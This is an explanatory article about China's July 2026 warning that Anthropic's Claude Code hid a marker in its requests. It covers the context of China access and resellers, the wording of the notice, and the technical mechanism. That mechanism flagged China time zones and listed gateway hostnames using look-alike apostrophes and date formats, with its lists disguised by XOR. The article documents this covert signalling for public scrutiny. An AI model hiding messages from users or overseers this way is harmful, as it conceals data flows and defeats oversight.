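# China's July 2026 warning that Anthropic's Claude Code contains a security backdoor

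## Claude Code and its use in China before the warning

On 8 July 2026, a platform that tracks software vulnerabilities for China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) warned that Claude Code, the coding tool of the American company Anthropic, contained a "security backdoor". English-language news calls the platform the National Vulnerability Database (NVDB). The alleged backdoor could send users' locations and identity-related identifiers to Anthropic without their consent, according to the NVDB statement in CBS News' *China warns of "security backdoor" in Anthropic AI coding tool* (2026). About a week earlier, developers had reported that Claude Code hid a marker in its requests that could flag a Chinese time zone or an intermediary server with links to China. Anthropic bars people and companies in China from using its products, but Chinese programmers had found many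 ways to use them anyway.

### What a coding agent does

Claude is Anthropic's family of language models, and Claude Code is a program that lets one of those models work on a programmer's own computer. A language model by itself takes in text and returns text. A coding agent also lets the model call tools that open or change a file, run a command or search a web page. The program runs each tool and passes the result back to the model. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes a cycle of gathering context, acting and checking the result, repeated until the task is complete. If a programmer types "fix the failing tests", the model might run the tests, read the error messages, search for the relevant source files, edit them and run the tests again. A long task can take dozens of such steps, and the programmer can interrupt at any point.

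Claude Code needs wide access to do all this. When a programmer starts it in a folder, it can read the files in that folder and its subfolders, and files elsewhere if the user permits. It can run any command the user could type, including package managers, system utilities and scripts. It can also read the project's state, including uncommitted edits, from git, the software most programmers use to record changes to their code.

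Permission settings limit what the model may do without the user's approval. In manual mode, the user must approve each file edit and each command. Looser modes either let the model edit files freely or use an automated check to block risky actions. Claude Code also takes a snapshot of each file before editing it, so the user can undo the edit. These snapshots cannot undo changes that a command made to a remote database or a live service.

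These controls apply to the model's actions. They give the user no say over what the program itself, as Anthropic wrote it, puts into its messages to the server, and the marker belonged to that part of the software. A developer who blogs under the name Thereallo made the connection when publishing an analysis of the marker. Most developers give these tools access to their files, command line, git and browser, wrote Thereallo (2026), in *Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests*, so the program that holds the access "should be boring". (Steganography is the hiding of a message inside something that looks ordinary.)

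### How a request reaches the model

The model runs on servers belonging to Anthropic or a cloud company, not on the programmer's machine. Claude Code therefore has to send it the conversation so far, the contents of files the program has opened, the output of commands and a set of standing instructions. This means some of a company's source code leaves its machines in ordinary use, with or without the marker.

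The system prompt comes before the user's own words. It tells the model how to behave and supplies facts it could not otherwise know, such as the date. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that Claude's web and mobile apps provide the date at the start of every conversation. Claude Code also has a line for it. When Thereallo inspected the program, the normal form of that line was "Today's date is 2026-06-30."

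Claude Code also adds other text to the system prompt, some of it openly. Anthropic's technical documentation describes a short block at the top that contains the program's version number and a fingerprint derived from the conversation. Anthropic's servers remove the block before processing the request, and users can turn it off. The release notes did not mention the marker, which was in the date line.

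The base URL setting, `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL`, determines which server Claude Code sends its requests to. An ordinary installation sends them straight to Anthropic unless the user changes this setting. Many organisations set it to the address of a gateway, a server between their programmers and the model. According to Anthropic's *Run Claude Code through a gateway*, Claude Code sends each request to the gateway with a credential that identifies the developer. The gateway then checks that credential, applies the organisation's rules on access and spending, and forwards the request to Anthropic or a cloud provider such as Amazon Bedrock, using a single credential shared across the organisation.

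Employers have ordinary reasons for using a gateway. Anthropic's *LLM gateway* explains that a gateway keeps the organisation's key off developers' laptops, lets managers see what each team is spending, and logs every model request for audits. Only model requests go through the gateway, though. Claude Code contacts Anthropic directly for version checks and downloads.

Users can also change the base URL to connect Claude Code to a model other than Claude. According to the programmer's guide *Use custom LLM providers in Claude Code*, several Chinese model makers, including those behind Kimi, DeepSeek and Qwen, publish instructions for doing this. Anthropic does not support the practice. Thereallo lists resellers of Claude among those who change the setting, along with people who use internal gateways, local proxies and research set-ups. A changed base URL alone is therefore weak evidence that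 someone is breaking Anthropic's rules.

### Anthropic's ban on China

Anthropic's terms of service prohibit the use of its products in China and certain other regions. The company explained its reasons most fully in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*, published on 4 September 2025. It argued that companies controlled by an authoritarian state can face legal demands to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and find these hard to resist wherever they operate and whatever their staff would prefer. If such companies build on Claude, Anthropic said, their work may serve an adversary's military and intelligence services. It also argued that Chinese companies could use Claude to improve their own models and "compete globally with trusted technology companies" from the United States and allied countries.

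The same statement extended the ban to any organisation controlled by owners in an unsupported region, including any firm more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based there. Chinese companies had been getting access through subsidiaries incorporated abroad. The Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company, for example, falls under the ban even if all its staff and servers are in Singapore.

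OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China either, as the Irish broadcaster RTÉ noted in its report on the change, but Anthropic tries unusually hard to enforce the rule. According to a 2026 WIRED article, *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic's Geolocation Restrictions*, the company closes accounts that it suspects people in China control, often without warning. In April 2026 it also began asking selected users for a government-issued photo ID and a live picture of themselves. Osawa reported in *Anthropic's ID Verification Imperils Chinese Founders* that one co-founder of a Beijing startup lost access to Claude Code after the new policy came in. The timing alone does not prove that the ID checks were the cause.

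### VPNs, foreign accounts and transfer stations

Claude Code became popular among Chinese programmers despite all this, according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *Alibaba to ban employees from using Anthropic's coding tool, source says* (2026). WIRED's reporters met academics and engineers at several Chinese technology companies who preferred Claude to domestic models for writing code. Osawa says that both big technology firms and startups got round the restrictions.

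Users in China can access Claude Code directly with a foreign phone number, a foreign means of payment and a virtual private network (VPN), which makes their traffic appear to come from another country. They can instead buy an account on Taobao, the Chinese shopping site, or from sellers on the messaging service Telegram. Either way, they risk losing the account if Anthropic detects them.

Many turned instead to resellers known as transfer stations (*zhongzhuanzhan*). *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026), the fullest account of them, describes a transfer station as a server outside China that accepts a user's requests, forwards them to Anthropic through a legitimate-looking account, and sends back the replies. The user enters the station's address as the base URL and pays in yuan through WeChat or Alipay, so needs neither a VPN nor a foreign bank card. Technically, this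 works like a corporate gateway, except that a stranger runs it. Customers include individual developers, businesses that route internal work through the station, and smaller resellers who buy in bulk.

AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of a word. Qian found that stations usually sold a dollar's worth of Claude tokens for about one yuan, or 70 to 90% below the official price. In the online discussion *Why are the tokens so cheap in China?*, a Chinese user describes dozens of services on Taobao that sell tokens for between a tenth and a fifth of the official price.

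Some of the discount comes from exploiting Anthropic's offers. Operators register accounts in bulk to collect free credit, resell other people's unused quotas, or divide one $200 monthly subscription among several customers. Others pay with stolen cards. Willison (2026), citing an investigation by Matt Lenhard, lists similar methods, including abusing free trials and reversing card payments.

A station can also secretly send a customer's request to a cheaper model and label the answer as Claude's. Qian cites an audit of 17 such services by CISPA, a German information security research centre, which found that this substitution was widespread. In one test on medical questions, a model sold as Google's Gemini 2.5 scored 37%, while the real one scored almost 84%.

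The operator can also keep a copy of everything on a server whose owner the customer does not know. For a coding agent, that means source code, instructions and the model's replies. Developers in China told Qian that the real profit came from selling these logs, but nobody has established how often operators sell them or who buys them. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* points out that much of Qian's account rests on interviews and circumstantial evidence, though the evidence for the prices is stronger than the evidence for the trade in logs.

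Such logs would be valuable for distillation, the training of one AI model on the outputs of another. AI companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, but a competitor can also use distillation to copy abilities that would take far more time and money to develop independently.

Anthropic objected to the resellers largely on this ground. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese laboratories of copying Claude and described one reseller network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, mixing distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. Qian disputes the emphasis, arguing that most people who use transfer stations are students, professors, hobbyists and working programmers who want a better tool at a price they can afford, and that the laboratories are a small part of a much larger market.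 Both accounts can be true, since the same station can serve both groups. But if Qian is right, a marker that identifies resellers' customers will mostly identify people who are not distilling anything.

AI services in China must register and pass a security assessment, which makes transfer stations technically illegal, but most operated without punishment. Qian judged in the spring of 2026 that the Chinese government was not especially motivated to cut developers off from advanced American models.

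Transfer stations posed a difficulty for Anthropic because its servers receive the station's network address, not the user's. But Claude Code runs on the user's computer, where it can read the time zone and the base URL, and the marker carried information about both back in the request.

### From the marker's launch to Alibaba's ban

An Anthropic employee said the marker launched in March 2026, but the Reddit user who first exposed it traced it to version 2.1.91, released on 2 April.

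- March 2026: Anthropic launches the marker as "an experiment", in the employee's words as AsiaOne quotes them.
- 2 April: Anthropic releases version 2.1.91, the first that the NVDB would later list as affected. The entry for it in Anthropic's *Changelog* does not mention the marker.
- 30 June: Thereallo publishes an analysis of version 2.1.196. The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users* (2026) credits the first exposure to a Reddit user, LegitMichel777.
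- 30 June: Anthropic releases version 2.1.197, the first outside the NVDB's range. The release notes, Anthropic's *v2.1.197*, announce a new model and are silent on the marker.
- 1 July: Anthropic is removing the marker, according to Semafor's *Anthropic rolls back China tracking code* (2026).
- 2 July: The Chinese technology company Alibaba tells staff in an internal memo that it will ban Claude Code at work. The news breaks on 3 July, in reports that include Shen (2026), in *Alibaba bans staff from using Claude Code over Anthropic spyware concerns*.
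- 8 July: The NVDB publishes its notice.
- 10 July: Alibaba's ban takes effect.

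## Who issued the warning and what it said

The notice of 8 July consists of a title and four sentences. The NVDB posted it on its website (中国新闻网 [China News Service], *风险提示！AI编程工具Claude Code存在安全后门隐患*, 2026) and on its WeChat account (Chow, *Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code 'backdoor' risks*, 2026). The technology site 手机中国 (CNMO) published *工信部发布风险提示：Claude Code存在安全后门隐患* (2026) at 13:23 Beijing time. Other Chinese outlets reprinted the full text within the hour, and their versions match almost character for character, so there is little doubt about the wording.

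### The four sentences

The official title, as given by the financial newspaper 证券时报 (Securities Times) in *工信部发布关于防范AI编程工具Claude Code安全后门隐患的风险提示*, describes the document as a "risk notice" (*fengxian tishi*) on guarding against an *anquan houmen yinhuan* in Claude Code. *Anquan houmen* means "security backdoor", and *yinhuan* is the usual Chinese word for a hidden danger, such as faulty wiring, that could cause harm but may not have done so yet.

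The NVDB states in its first sentence that its monitoring recently found this danger in Claude Code and that "the harm is serious" (*weihai yanzhong*). This wording is slightly softer than saying outright that Claude Code contains a backdoor. *China issues 'backdoor' security alert over Anthropic's Claude Code* (Reuters, 2026) keeps the nuance by referring to a "backdoor" risk. But in its last sentence the NVDB treats "the relevant backdoor code" as real and says a newer version no longer contains it. The notice therefore does assert a backdoor, whether or not the word suits the marker.

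The NVDB does not explain why it considers the harm serious. It gives no severity score, names no victim and does not say what an attacker or Anthropic could do with the information. Chow translates the phrase a little loosely as "a serious threat"; *weihai* means harm or damage.

The second sentence describes Claude Code as an AI programming tool from the American company Anthropic that can write and repair code on its own from written instructions. This is accurate, but it leaves out that the program can read files and run commands, which is the main reason a security team would worry about hidden behaviour in it. It also leaves out Anthropic's ban on use in China.

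The NVDB's central allegation is that Claude Code has a built-in monitoring mechanism that can send sensitive information, such as users' region and identity identifiers, to a remote server without their consent. It lists the affected versions as 2.1.91 to 2.1.196. Quartz (2026), citing the American broadcaster CNBC, dates the last of those releases to 29 June.

English translations of the notice lose some detail. They use "monitoring" for two different Chinese words. The notice uses *jiance*, a neutral term for measuring or keeping watch, for the NVDB's own monitoring, and *jiankong*, a word also used for surveillance cameras, for the mechanism in Claude Code. The data includes the user's *diyu*, or region, which Reuters translated as "geographic location". That phrase could suggest a position on a map, but a region can be as large as a country.

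"Identity identifiers" (*shenfen biaoshi*) is the vaguest term in the notice. The NVDB does not define it, and it could mean an account name, a device number or a label that puts the user in some category. Many people would take it to mean that the mechanism revealed their identity to Anthropic. Developers had made a smaller claim about the marker, which carried information about the time zone and the base URL. The Chinese word *deng*, translated above as "such as", leaves the list open, so the NVDB may be alleging that Claude Code could also send other data.

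The NVDB wrote that the program "can" send this information, but it did not say how many users were affected or identify the remote server. *China Calls Claude Code a Security Risk Amid Deepening Anthropic-Alibaba Dispute* (McCann, 2026) attributes to the database a claim about Anthropic's servers. The notice does not name Anthropic as the recipient, although the marker did travel in requests meant for the company's models.

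The warning advises organisations and users to check their systems immediately and either uninstall the affected versions or upgrade to the latest secure version without the backdoor code. It also advises them to control development tools' external connections on core business networks more tightly and monitor their traffic more closely, to prevent sensitive data from being sent out improperly.

Two days later, the Chinese outlet 动静新闻 (Dongjing News) published a milder description in *工信部发布提示：美国AI编程工具Claude Code存在安全风险隐患* (2026). It attributed its information to the state broadcaster and wrote of a "security risk" instead of a backdoor. It described a mechanism for detecting Chinese users that sent back their region and the proxy (a server that relays a user's traffic) they were using, but did not mention identity identifiers. This account is closer to what developers had found and, unlike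 the NVDB, states outright that the mechanism was aimed at Chinese users. However, it was a news item and did not announce a correction to the notice.

### The ministry's platform

The NVDB's Chinese name translates as the Cybersecurity Threat and Vulnerability Information Sharing Platform. The MIIT's cybersecurity bureau set it up, and it began work on 1 September 2021, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards and regulation. *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), a study for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, gives the most detailed description of how the platform works. Cary and Del Rosso found that the bureau ran it with oversight from four other organisations: a telecommunications research academy, an industrial cybersecurity centre, a software testing centre and an automotive research centre.

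Cary and Del Rosso found five specialised databases under the platform that cover general network products, industrial control systems, internet-connected vehicles, mobile apps, and the Chinese-made information technology that government offices use. The databases had separate websites but shared a login system. The platform's users needed Chinese nationality and a Chinese telephone number, and could access it only between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m. Beijing time.

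The platform's legal basis is the Provisions on the Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products (English translations of the title vary). The MIIT, the Ministry of Public Security and the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued the rules on 12 July 2021. They took effect on the day the NVDB opened. According to Duan and Xie (2021), in *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*, the Cyberspace Administration coordinates the work and the MIIT has general charge of managing vulnerabilities. The Chinese edition of their review adds that the MIIT also supervises the telecommunications and internet industries, while the Ministry of Public Security pursues people who exploit vulnerabilities to commit crimes.

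A vulnerability is a flaw in code that an attacker can exploit. Companies that provide network products, including software, must report vulnerabilities in them to the MIIT's platform within two days of discovery. According to SESEC, a report must include the product's name, model and version, and the flaw's technical characteristics, harm and range of impact. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026*, a legal guide, describes the two-day deadline as still in force.

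The duty may extend to flaws in other companies' products. Cary and Del Rosso point to December 2021, when Chinese regulators suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business after the company failed to report a flaw in Log4j, software it did not own.

The rules also bar researchers from disclosing a vulnerability before a fix is available, unless they coordinate with the product's owner and the MIIT. Researchers may not exaggerate a vulnerability's severity or release code that demonstrates how to exploit it.

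The NVDB therefore mostly collects reports and passes them to other parts of the government. In 2023, Cary and Del Rosso found that it did not publish vulnerabilities. Unlike the reports that companies file, the Claude Code notice was a public warning. It cites neither the 2021 rules nor any other law.

### Three databases with similar names

China has two older national databases whose names are easy to confuse with the NVDB's. The China National Vulnerability Database (CNVD) belongs to CNCERT, the country's computer emergency response centre, which helps organisations deal with cyberattacks. The China National Vulnerability Database of Information Security (CNNVD) belongs to an evaluation centre under the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. When English-language news calls the NVDB "China's National Vulnerability Database", the name is almost the same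 as the CNVD's usual English name. The Chinese names of the NVDB and the CNVD also end in the same words, "sharing platform".

| Database | Who runs it | Where its reports come from | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVDB | The MIIT's cybersecurity bureau | Companies, which must report within two days | No vulnerabilities as of 2023; public warnings such as the Claude Code notice |
| CNVD | CNCERT | Voluntary reports, partner databases and, since 2021, the NVDB | Vulnerabilities and advisories for defenders, though fewer since 2021 |
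| CNNVD | An evaluation centre under the Ministry of State Security | Partner companies, 151 of them in 2023, which agree to supply vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities that are already public elsewhere |

The difference matters because the CNNVD's reputation would affect how people judged any warning it issued. Cary and Del Rosso cite 2017 research by the American security company Recorded Future indicating that the Ministry of State Security withheld serious vulnerabilities from the CNNVD so that the ministry's hackers could use them first. Bitsight's *Red Vulns Rising* describes the CNNVD as built to support China's offensive capabilities, and the CNVD as a more traditional catalogue for defenders.

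The three systems do exchange information. The 2021 rules require the MIIT to pass the reports the NVDB receives to CNCERT and the police ministry. Reports can then reach a Beijing office of the Ministry of State Security, because that office is a partner of CNCERT's database, the CNVD. The Strategist's *How China is using network vulnerabilities to boost its cyber capabilities* notes that a government infographic also encourages companies to send vulnerabilities to other databases, including the CNNVD. These links raise concerns about what happens to secret vulnerabilities, but they have little bearing on the Claude Code notice, which was about behaviour that developers had already made public.

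Several reports misidentified the issuer. McCann calls it the "CNVDB", but SESEC's list shows those letters in the web address of the NVDB's database for general network products. The Taiwanese site TechNews, in *稱 Claude Code 藏後門，工信部公告建議中國使用者解除安裝* (2026), names that database as the issuer and abbreviates it as NVDB. This is closer, and the specialised database may have contributed, but the notice credits the main platform. PC Gamer's *China's National Vulnerability Database warns that recent Claude Code models have a security backdoor* calls the issuer a "cybersecurity firm" associated with the Chinese government, though it is a government platform. The article also mentions concerns about Claude models, whereas the notice covers only the Claude Code program. MLex's *China cybersecurity unit warns against Anthropic's Claude Code* (2026) comes closest to the platform's proper name.

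There is no sign that a second Chinese authority issued its own warning. Searches for a warning from the Ministry of State Security or CNCERT return the NVDB's notice instead. Reuters, Chow and the Chinese reports of 8 July attribute no warning to the Cyberspace Administration, although there could be a notice that the press did not cover. The item of 10 July is worded differently but also credits the MIIT's platform.

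### What the notice leaves out

The marker had been public knowledge for eight days when the NVDB published its notice, and Anthropic had already acknowledged it. The NVDB mentioned neither fact and credited the finding to its own monitoring. But CNMO told its Chinese readers the same day that the affair began with a developer's post on Reddit, and it summarised how the marker worked and how Anthropic had explained it.

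The NVDB's claim may still be true. *Jiance* can cover watching foreign forums for security news, and the platform's staff may have examined the program themselves after reading about it. A Chinese company could also have reported the marker to them. But nothing in the notice demonstrates independent work. The version range begins with the release the Reddit user had traced the marker to and ends with the release Thereallo had analysed. Anyone following the public discussion could have given that range, although a competent test of the program would presumably have produced it too.

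The notice also lacks the technical detail others would need to check the finding. It includes no code from the program and no method of testing for the mechanism. It does not give the conditions that triggered the marker, so it treats every copy of the affected versions alike. CNMO reported that the program ran its checks only when the user had a proxy switched on. A company whose programmers connected directly to Anthropic could not have learned from the notice whether the direct connection made a difference.

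In September 2021, the CNVD issued a much more detailed warning about a flaw in MSHTML, a component of Microsoft Windows that displays web content. *网络安全预警通报 第二十一期* (2021), from 西安交通大学网络信息中心 (the network centre of Xi'an Jiaotong University), reproduces the text. The advisory explained how an attacker hides a malicious component in an Office document, persuades the victim to open it and then gains the victim's permissions on the computer. The CNVD rated the flaw "high risk" and gave reference numbers for the advisory and for the flaw's entries in its own catalogue and in CVE, the international list of known vulnerabilities.

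The Claude Code notice has no identifying number, which security teams use to confirm that two reports concern the same problem. The MIIT's platform appears to have its own numbering system, since Cary and Del Rosso found reports on it labelled CSVD. They also found that one of the platform's supporting organisations had commissioned a method for scoring severity, but the notice's only description of severity is "the harm is serious".

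The comparison is limited because the 2021 advisory came from a different database and dealt with an accidental flaw that outsiders could exploit. Anthropic put the marker into Claude Code on purpose, and vulnerability numbers are less suited to deliberate features. A short public warning is also written for different readers than a technical advisory. The ban on publishing exploit code might be another reason for caution, but it hardly explains why the warning left out the trigger conditions, which were already circulating in English and Chinese.

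A company that only wanted to comply could use the version numbers to check which release each programmer had installed, then remove or update it. Its staff would have had to look up the replacement themselves, because the NVDB recommended "the latest secure version" without naming 2.1.197 or any other release. To find out whether Claude Code had marked their own requests, and what the marks meant, they needed the developers' analyses.

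## How the hidden marker in Claude Code worked

Thereallo and the Reddit user LegitMichel777 both took apart release 2.1.196 and describe the same mechanism. *Secret Claude tracker shocks users after Anthropic's anti-surveillance stance* (Belanger, 2026) credits Thereallo with the discovery. According to the Taiwanese technology site KOCPC, LegitMichel777 noticed that the release disabled Remote Control, a feature for steering a session from another device, when a proxy was in use, and looked for the reason.

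Thereallo was checking an installed copy of Claude Code for privacy reasons. Claude Code comes as a program file containing JavaScript, and Anthropic's build process shortens function names to strings such as `Zup`, which makes the code slow to read but does not hide what it does. Thereallo found a function that could alter the date sentence in the system prompt and published a tidied version of the code. The file had Anthropic's digital signature, dated 29 June 2026, so it was the company's own release, not a tampered copy.

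Thereallo's own computer would have sent the ordinary date because its base URL was unset, so Thereallo discovered the marker by reading the code rather than from a marked request. Schmalbach (2026), in *Claude Code Is Quietly Fingerprinting China-Linked API Routers*, went further by reproducing the function locally and recording the sentence it produced for several combinations of address and time zone. Schmalbach used the Linux package, whereas Thereallo's file had an Apple-style signature, so the two analyses cover different builds.

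Others confirmed the finding. According to Agentpedia's *The Claude Code Hidden-Signal Story, Explained*, the security researcher Adnane Khan found the same behaviour in versions 2.1.193, 2.1.195 and 2.1.196, and judged the report "verified true in every material particular". The Chinese security company Antiy did its own reverse engineering. Antiy's *From Paper Preannouncement to Crossing the Line* is scathing about Anthropic, but its technical account of the checks agrees with Thereallo's. 屠 (2026) pointed out in *偷藏3个月，Anthropic删除识别“中国AI”的隐藏代码，官方回应* that Anthropic did not dispute the details when it responded.

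### When the check ran

The function first checked the base URL. If the setting was empty or pointed to `api.anthropic.com`, the function stopped and returned the ordinary date sentence. This happened for most users, including many in China, such as programmers who connected directly to Anthropic with a foreign account and a VPN.

The only "proxy" that mattered to the check was a gateway in the base URL setting. Schmalbach found that the function did not look up the computer's public network address, inspect its network connections or search for VPN software. News reports often said that the check ran when the user had a "proxy" switched on, which suggests a VPN. Chinese coverage added to the confusion because *daili* can mean either a proxy or an agent. IT之家's *Anthropic回应Claude Code暗藏代码检测中国用户* (2026) reported that the check ran when the user turned on an AI agent, which would have included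 everyone who used Claude Code.

With any other base URL, the function then checked whether the computer's time zone was `Asia/Shanghai`, the standard setting for mainland China, or `Asia/Urumqi`, named after the capital of Xinjiang. Because it compared names rather than clock times, it did not flag computers set to Hong Kong, Taipei or Singapore, which share Shanghai's time.

It then took the hostname (the part of a web address that names the server, such as `api.deepseek.com`) from the base URL and compared it with two lists.

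### The two lists

The first list had 147 domains. A gateway matched if its hostname was identical to an entry or was a subdomain of one. The first entry was `cn`, so every address under China's national domain matched, whoever owned it. Many of the other entries were Chinese companies' domains, including `baidu.com`, `bytedance.net`, `jd.com` and `alibaba-inc.com`. The list also contained `aliyuncs.com`, which Alibaba's cloud business uses for services it hosts, so a foreign company's gateway at an `aliyuncs.com` address would also have matched. Other entries appear to belong to resellers and other services that relay requests to Claude, such as `claude-opus.top`, `openclaude.me` and `proxyai.com`.

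Some of these entries puzzled commenters on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, because Baidu's search engine and the social network Xiaohongshu are not obvious places to buy access to Claude. One commenter suggested that Chinese companies were giving their programmers access through gateways on their internal networks. That would explain the entries, since such a gateway would probably have an address under the company's own domain.

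The second list had 11 keywords: `deepseek`, `moonshot`, `minimax`, `xaminim`, `zhipu`, `bigmodel`, `baichuan`, `stepfun`, `01ai`, `dashscope` and `volces`. Most are the names of Chinese AI laboratories or their services, and `xaminim` is "minimax" backwards. For this list, a match anywhere in the hostname was enough. This let the function catch addresses missing from the first list, such as `api.deepseek.com`, but it could also flag unrelated ones. "Minimax" is also a term in game theory, so a university server with "minimax" in its hostname would have counted as a link to a Chinese laboratory.

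Anthropic stored both lists in disguised form. Computers represent each letter as a number, and the program combined each number with 91 using an operation called XOR. Repeating the operation with 91 restores the original number. The letters "cn", for example, are 99 and 110, which become 56 and 53, the codes for the characters "8" and "5". The program then stored the result in base64, a common way of writing arbitrary data as plain letters and digits.

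This is much weaker than encryption, because the number needed to reverse it was in the same file. But a search of the program for "baidu" or "deepseek" would not have found these lists, and Schmalbach thought the disguise could achieve little else.

### Three bits in a date line

Claude Code encoded the results of the three checks in the sentence that told the model the date. The two hostname checks determined which of four similar-looking characters appeared in the word "Today's". The time zone determined whether the date had hyphens or slashes.

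| Gateway's hostname | Character used | Any other time zone | Asia/Shanghai or Asia/Urumqi |
|---|---|---|---|
| On neither list | Apostrophe (U+0027) | Today's date is 2026-06-30. | Today's date is 2026/06/30. |
| Matches a domain only | Right single quotation mark (U+2019) | Today’s date is 2026-06-30. | Today’s date is 2026/06/30. |
| Contains a keyword only | Modifier letter apostrophe (U+02BC) | Todayʼs date is 2026-06-30. | Todayʼs date is 2026/06/30. |
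| Both | Modifier letter prime (U+02B9) | Todayʹs date is 2026-06-30. | Todayʹs date is 2026/06/30. |

The codes in brackets come from Unicode, the standard that gives every written character its own number, so a computer can distinguish four marks that look nearly identical to a person. Four characters and two date formats make eight combinations, which is three bits of information, the equivalent of three yes-or-no answers.

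Thereallo called the technique prompt steganography. Steganography hides the fact that there is a secret message, while anyone who intercepts an encrypted letter can tell that it contains one. The date line served a real purpose, so a reader had no reason to examine it, and even a suspicious reader could have missed the difference in punctuation. Penligent's *Claude Code Backdoor, Hidden Tracker, What the Prompt Steganography Actually Did* points out that text editors may replace unusual quotation marks when someone copies the sentence, and logging systems may also replace them, so neither a screenshot nor a pasted copy is good evidence.

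Ordinary telemetry would have put the same information in a labelled field, which a company's security staff or a reseller could find, question or block. One commenter on Hacker News argued that the signal was hidden because a dishonest gateway operator would delete or falsify an open field.

The `DISABLE_TELEMETRY` setting turns off Claude Code's documented reporting of operational data. Penligent found no public documentation on whether it also turned off the marker. The functions that Thereallo published do not check the setting, so it probably had no effect on the marker.

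### Four examples

On a laptop set to Shanghai time with the base URL `https://deepseek.cn`, one of the addresses Schmalbach tried, the function continues because the address is not Anthropic's. The time zone matches, so the hyphens in the date become slashes. The hostname ends in `.cn`, which matches the domain list, and contains "deepseek", which matches the keyword list. The program therefore writes "Todayʹs date is 2026/06/30.", with the modifier letter prime. Schmalbach's reproduction gave this result.

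If the owner of the same laptop switches to Anthropic's own server, the function stops at once and the sentence has an ordinary apostrophe and hyphens, even though the laptop is still set to Shanghai time. Anthropic may detect this user in some other way, but not with the marker.

A developer in London might connect through an approved company gateway at `ai-gateway.example.co.uk`. The address is not Anthropic's, so the function continues past the first test, but the hostname is on neither list and the time zone is British, so the function returns the same sentence as it would for a direct connection. Only seven of the eight combinations therefore change the sentence, and Anthropic could not tell from the date line alone that this developer was using a gateway. If the same developer travelled to Shanghai and set the laptop's clock to local time, Claude Code would send a date with slashes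 through the same gateway.

Another developer in London buys access through `proxyai.com`, which is on the domain list. The date keeps its hyphens, but the apostrophe becomes a right single quotation mark. Schmalbach got this result with the time zone set to Berlin, which the function treats the same as London. A programmer outside China using a gateway under `baidu.com` would send the same character. IT之家 says this character indicates a Chinese domain that does not belong to an AI laboratory, but it could equally mean a reseller, because the marker did not show which entry had matched.

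Anyone who knew about the check could evade it easily.

### From the gateway to Anthropic

Schmalbach captured no live traffic, and Thereallo's computer would not have produced a marker. Any account of what happened to a marked request after it left the user's machine is therefore an inference from the code.

A marked request went first to the gateway, whose operator could read it. Anthropic received the marker only if the gateway forwarded the system prompt intact. If a transfer station secretly substituted a cheaper model, Anthropic would not have received the request or its marker.

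Commenters on Hacker News asked why Claude Code would look for the keyword "deepseek" in the address. When a programmer connects Claude Code to DeepSeek's own model, the request and its marker go to DeepSeek, so Anthropic learns nothing from the marker. Some commenters suggested that a laboratory might run a gateway that recorded programmers' sessions and forwarded them to Claude to collect its answers. Anthropic would then receive marked requests from a server connected with the laboratory. This explanation is plausible and fits Anthropic's stated aim of preventing distillation, but the commenters were guessing.

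Another commenter wondered whether Claude Code also had a separate channel to Anthropic. The program does make some direct calls even when a gateway is in use. Anthropic's *LLM gateway protocol* describes one example, a check on whether a feature called fast mode is available, which goes straight to `api.anthropic.com`. But the code that Thereallo published places the marker only in the model's context, and nothing in it suggests that the marker was sent with such calls.

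The same context can also include the user's email address. In the code that Thereallo published, the date line sits beside an optional entry reading "The user's email address is", followed by the address in plain text. The program includes this entry when it has an email address for the user, regardless of the time zone or the gateway. A marked request could therefore carry both the marker and the address, which would let anyone who received it connect the marker with a named account.

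This may be relevant to the NVDB's claim that Claude Code could send "identity identifiers". An email address can identify a person, unlike the three bits, which would have been the same for everyone in Shanghai who used the same gateway. But there is no way to know whether the NVDB meant the email address.

How Anthropic used the marker is also unknown. Thereallo thought the company's servers probably read it, which is the obvious reason for sending it. Antiy concluded that examining the program on the user's computer cannot show whether Anthropic then blocked the account, sent the request to a different model or did nothing. Anthropic has not published its server code. The date line could express at most eight combinations, and Anthropic may have used only some of them.

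### The first and last affected versions

There is good evidence that the marker first appeared in version 2.1.91, released on 2 April. Schmalbach compared neighbouring releases and found that 2.1.90 inserted the date into a fixed sentence, while 2.1.91 instead called a function that examined the base URL. The same function was in 2.1.92.

Thariq Shihipar, the Anthropic engineer who said the experiment launched in March, may have meant the month when internal work on it began, or he may have misremembered.

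Khan's checks and the analyses by Thereallo and Schmalbach show that the marker was still present in late June, up to version 2.1.196. The checks don't cover about a hundred version numbers in the middle of the range. Anthropic could have removed the function and put it back, but it seems more likely that the function was there throughout, as the NVDB's continuous range implies.

The status of 2.1.197 is much less clear. The NVDB left it out of the affected range, and Agentpedia states that this version removed the code. Neither reports a technical test of it, and the release dates raise some doubt. After the marker had become public, Shihipar wrote in a post quoted by The Decoder that the team had approved the removal and that it "should be fully rolled back in tomorrow's release". According to 屠, this meant the 1 July release. IT之家 gave the date as 2 July, probably because it was using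 Beijing time.

Anthropic's release page on GitHub dates version 2.1.197 to 30 June at 17:56. Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.197* (2026), from a site that tracks software updates, dates it to 29 June at 19:16 UTC, before the two developers had published anything. The next release fits the promise better. Anthropic's *v2.1.198* is dated 1 July at 20:45, when it was already 2 July in Beijing. Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.198* (2026) gives 06:17 UTC on 1 July. The times may differ because the tracker records when Anthropic uploaded the software and GitHub records when Anthropic published the notes.

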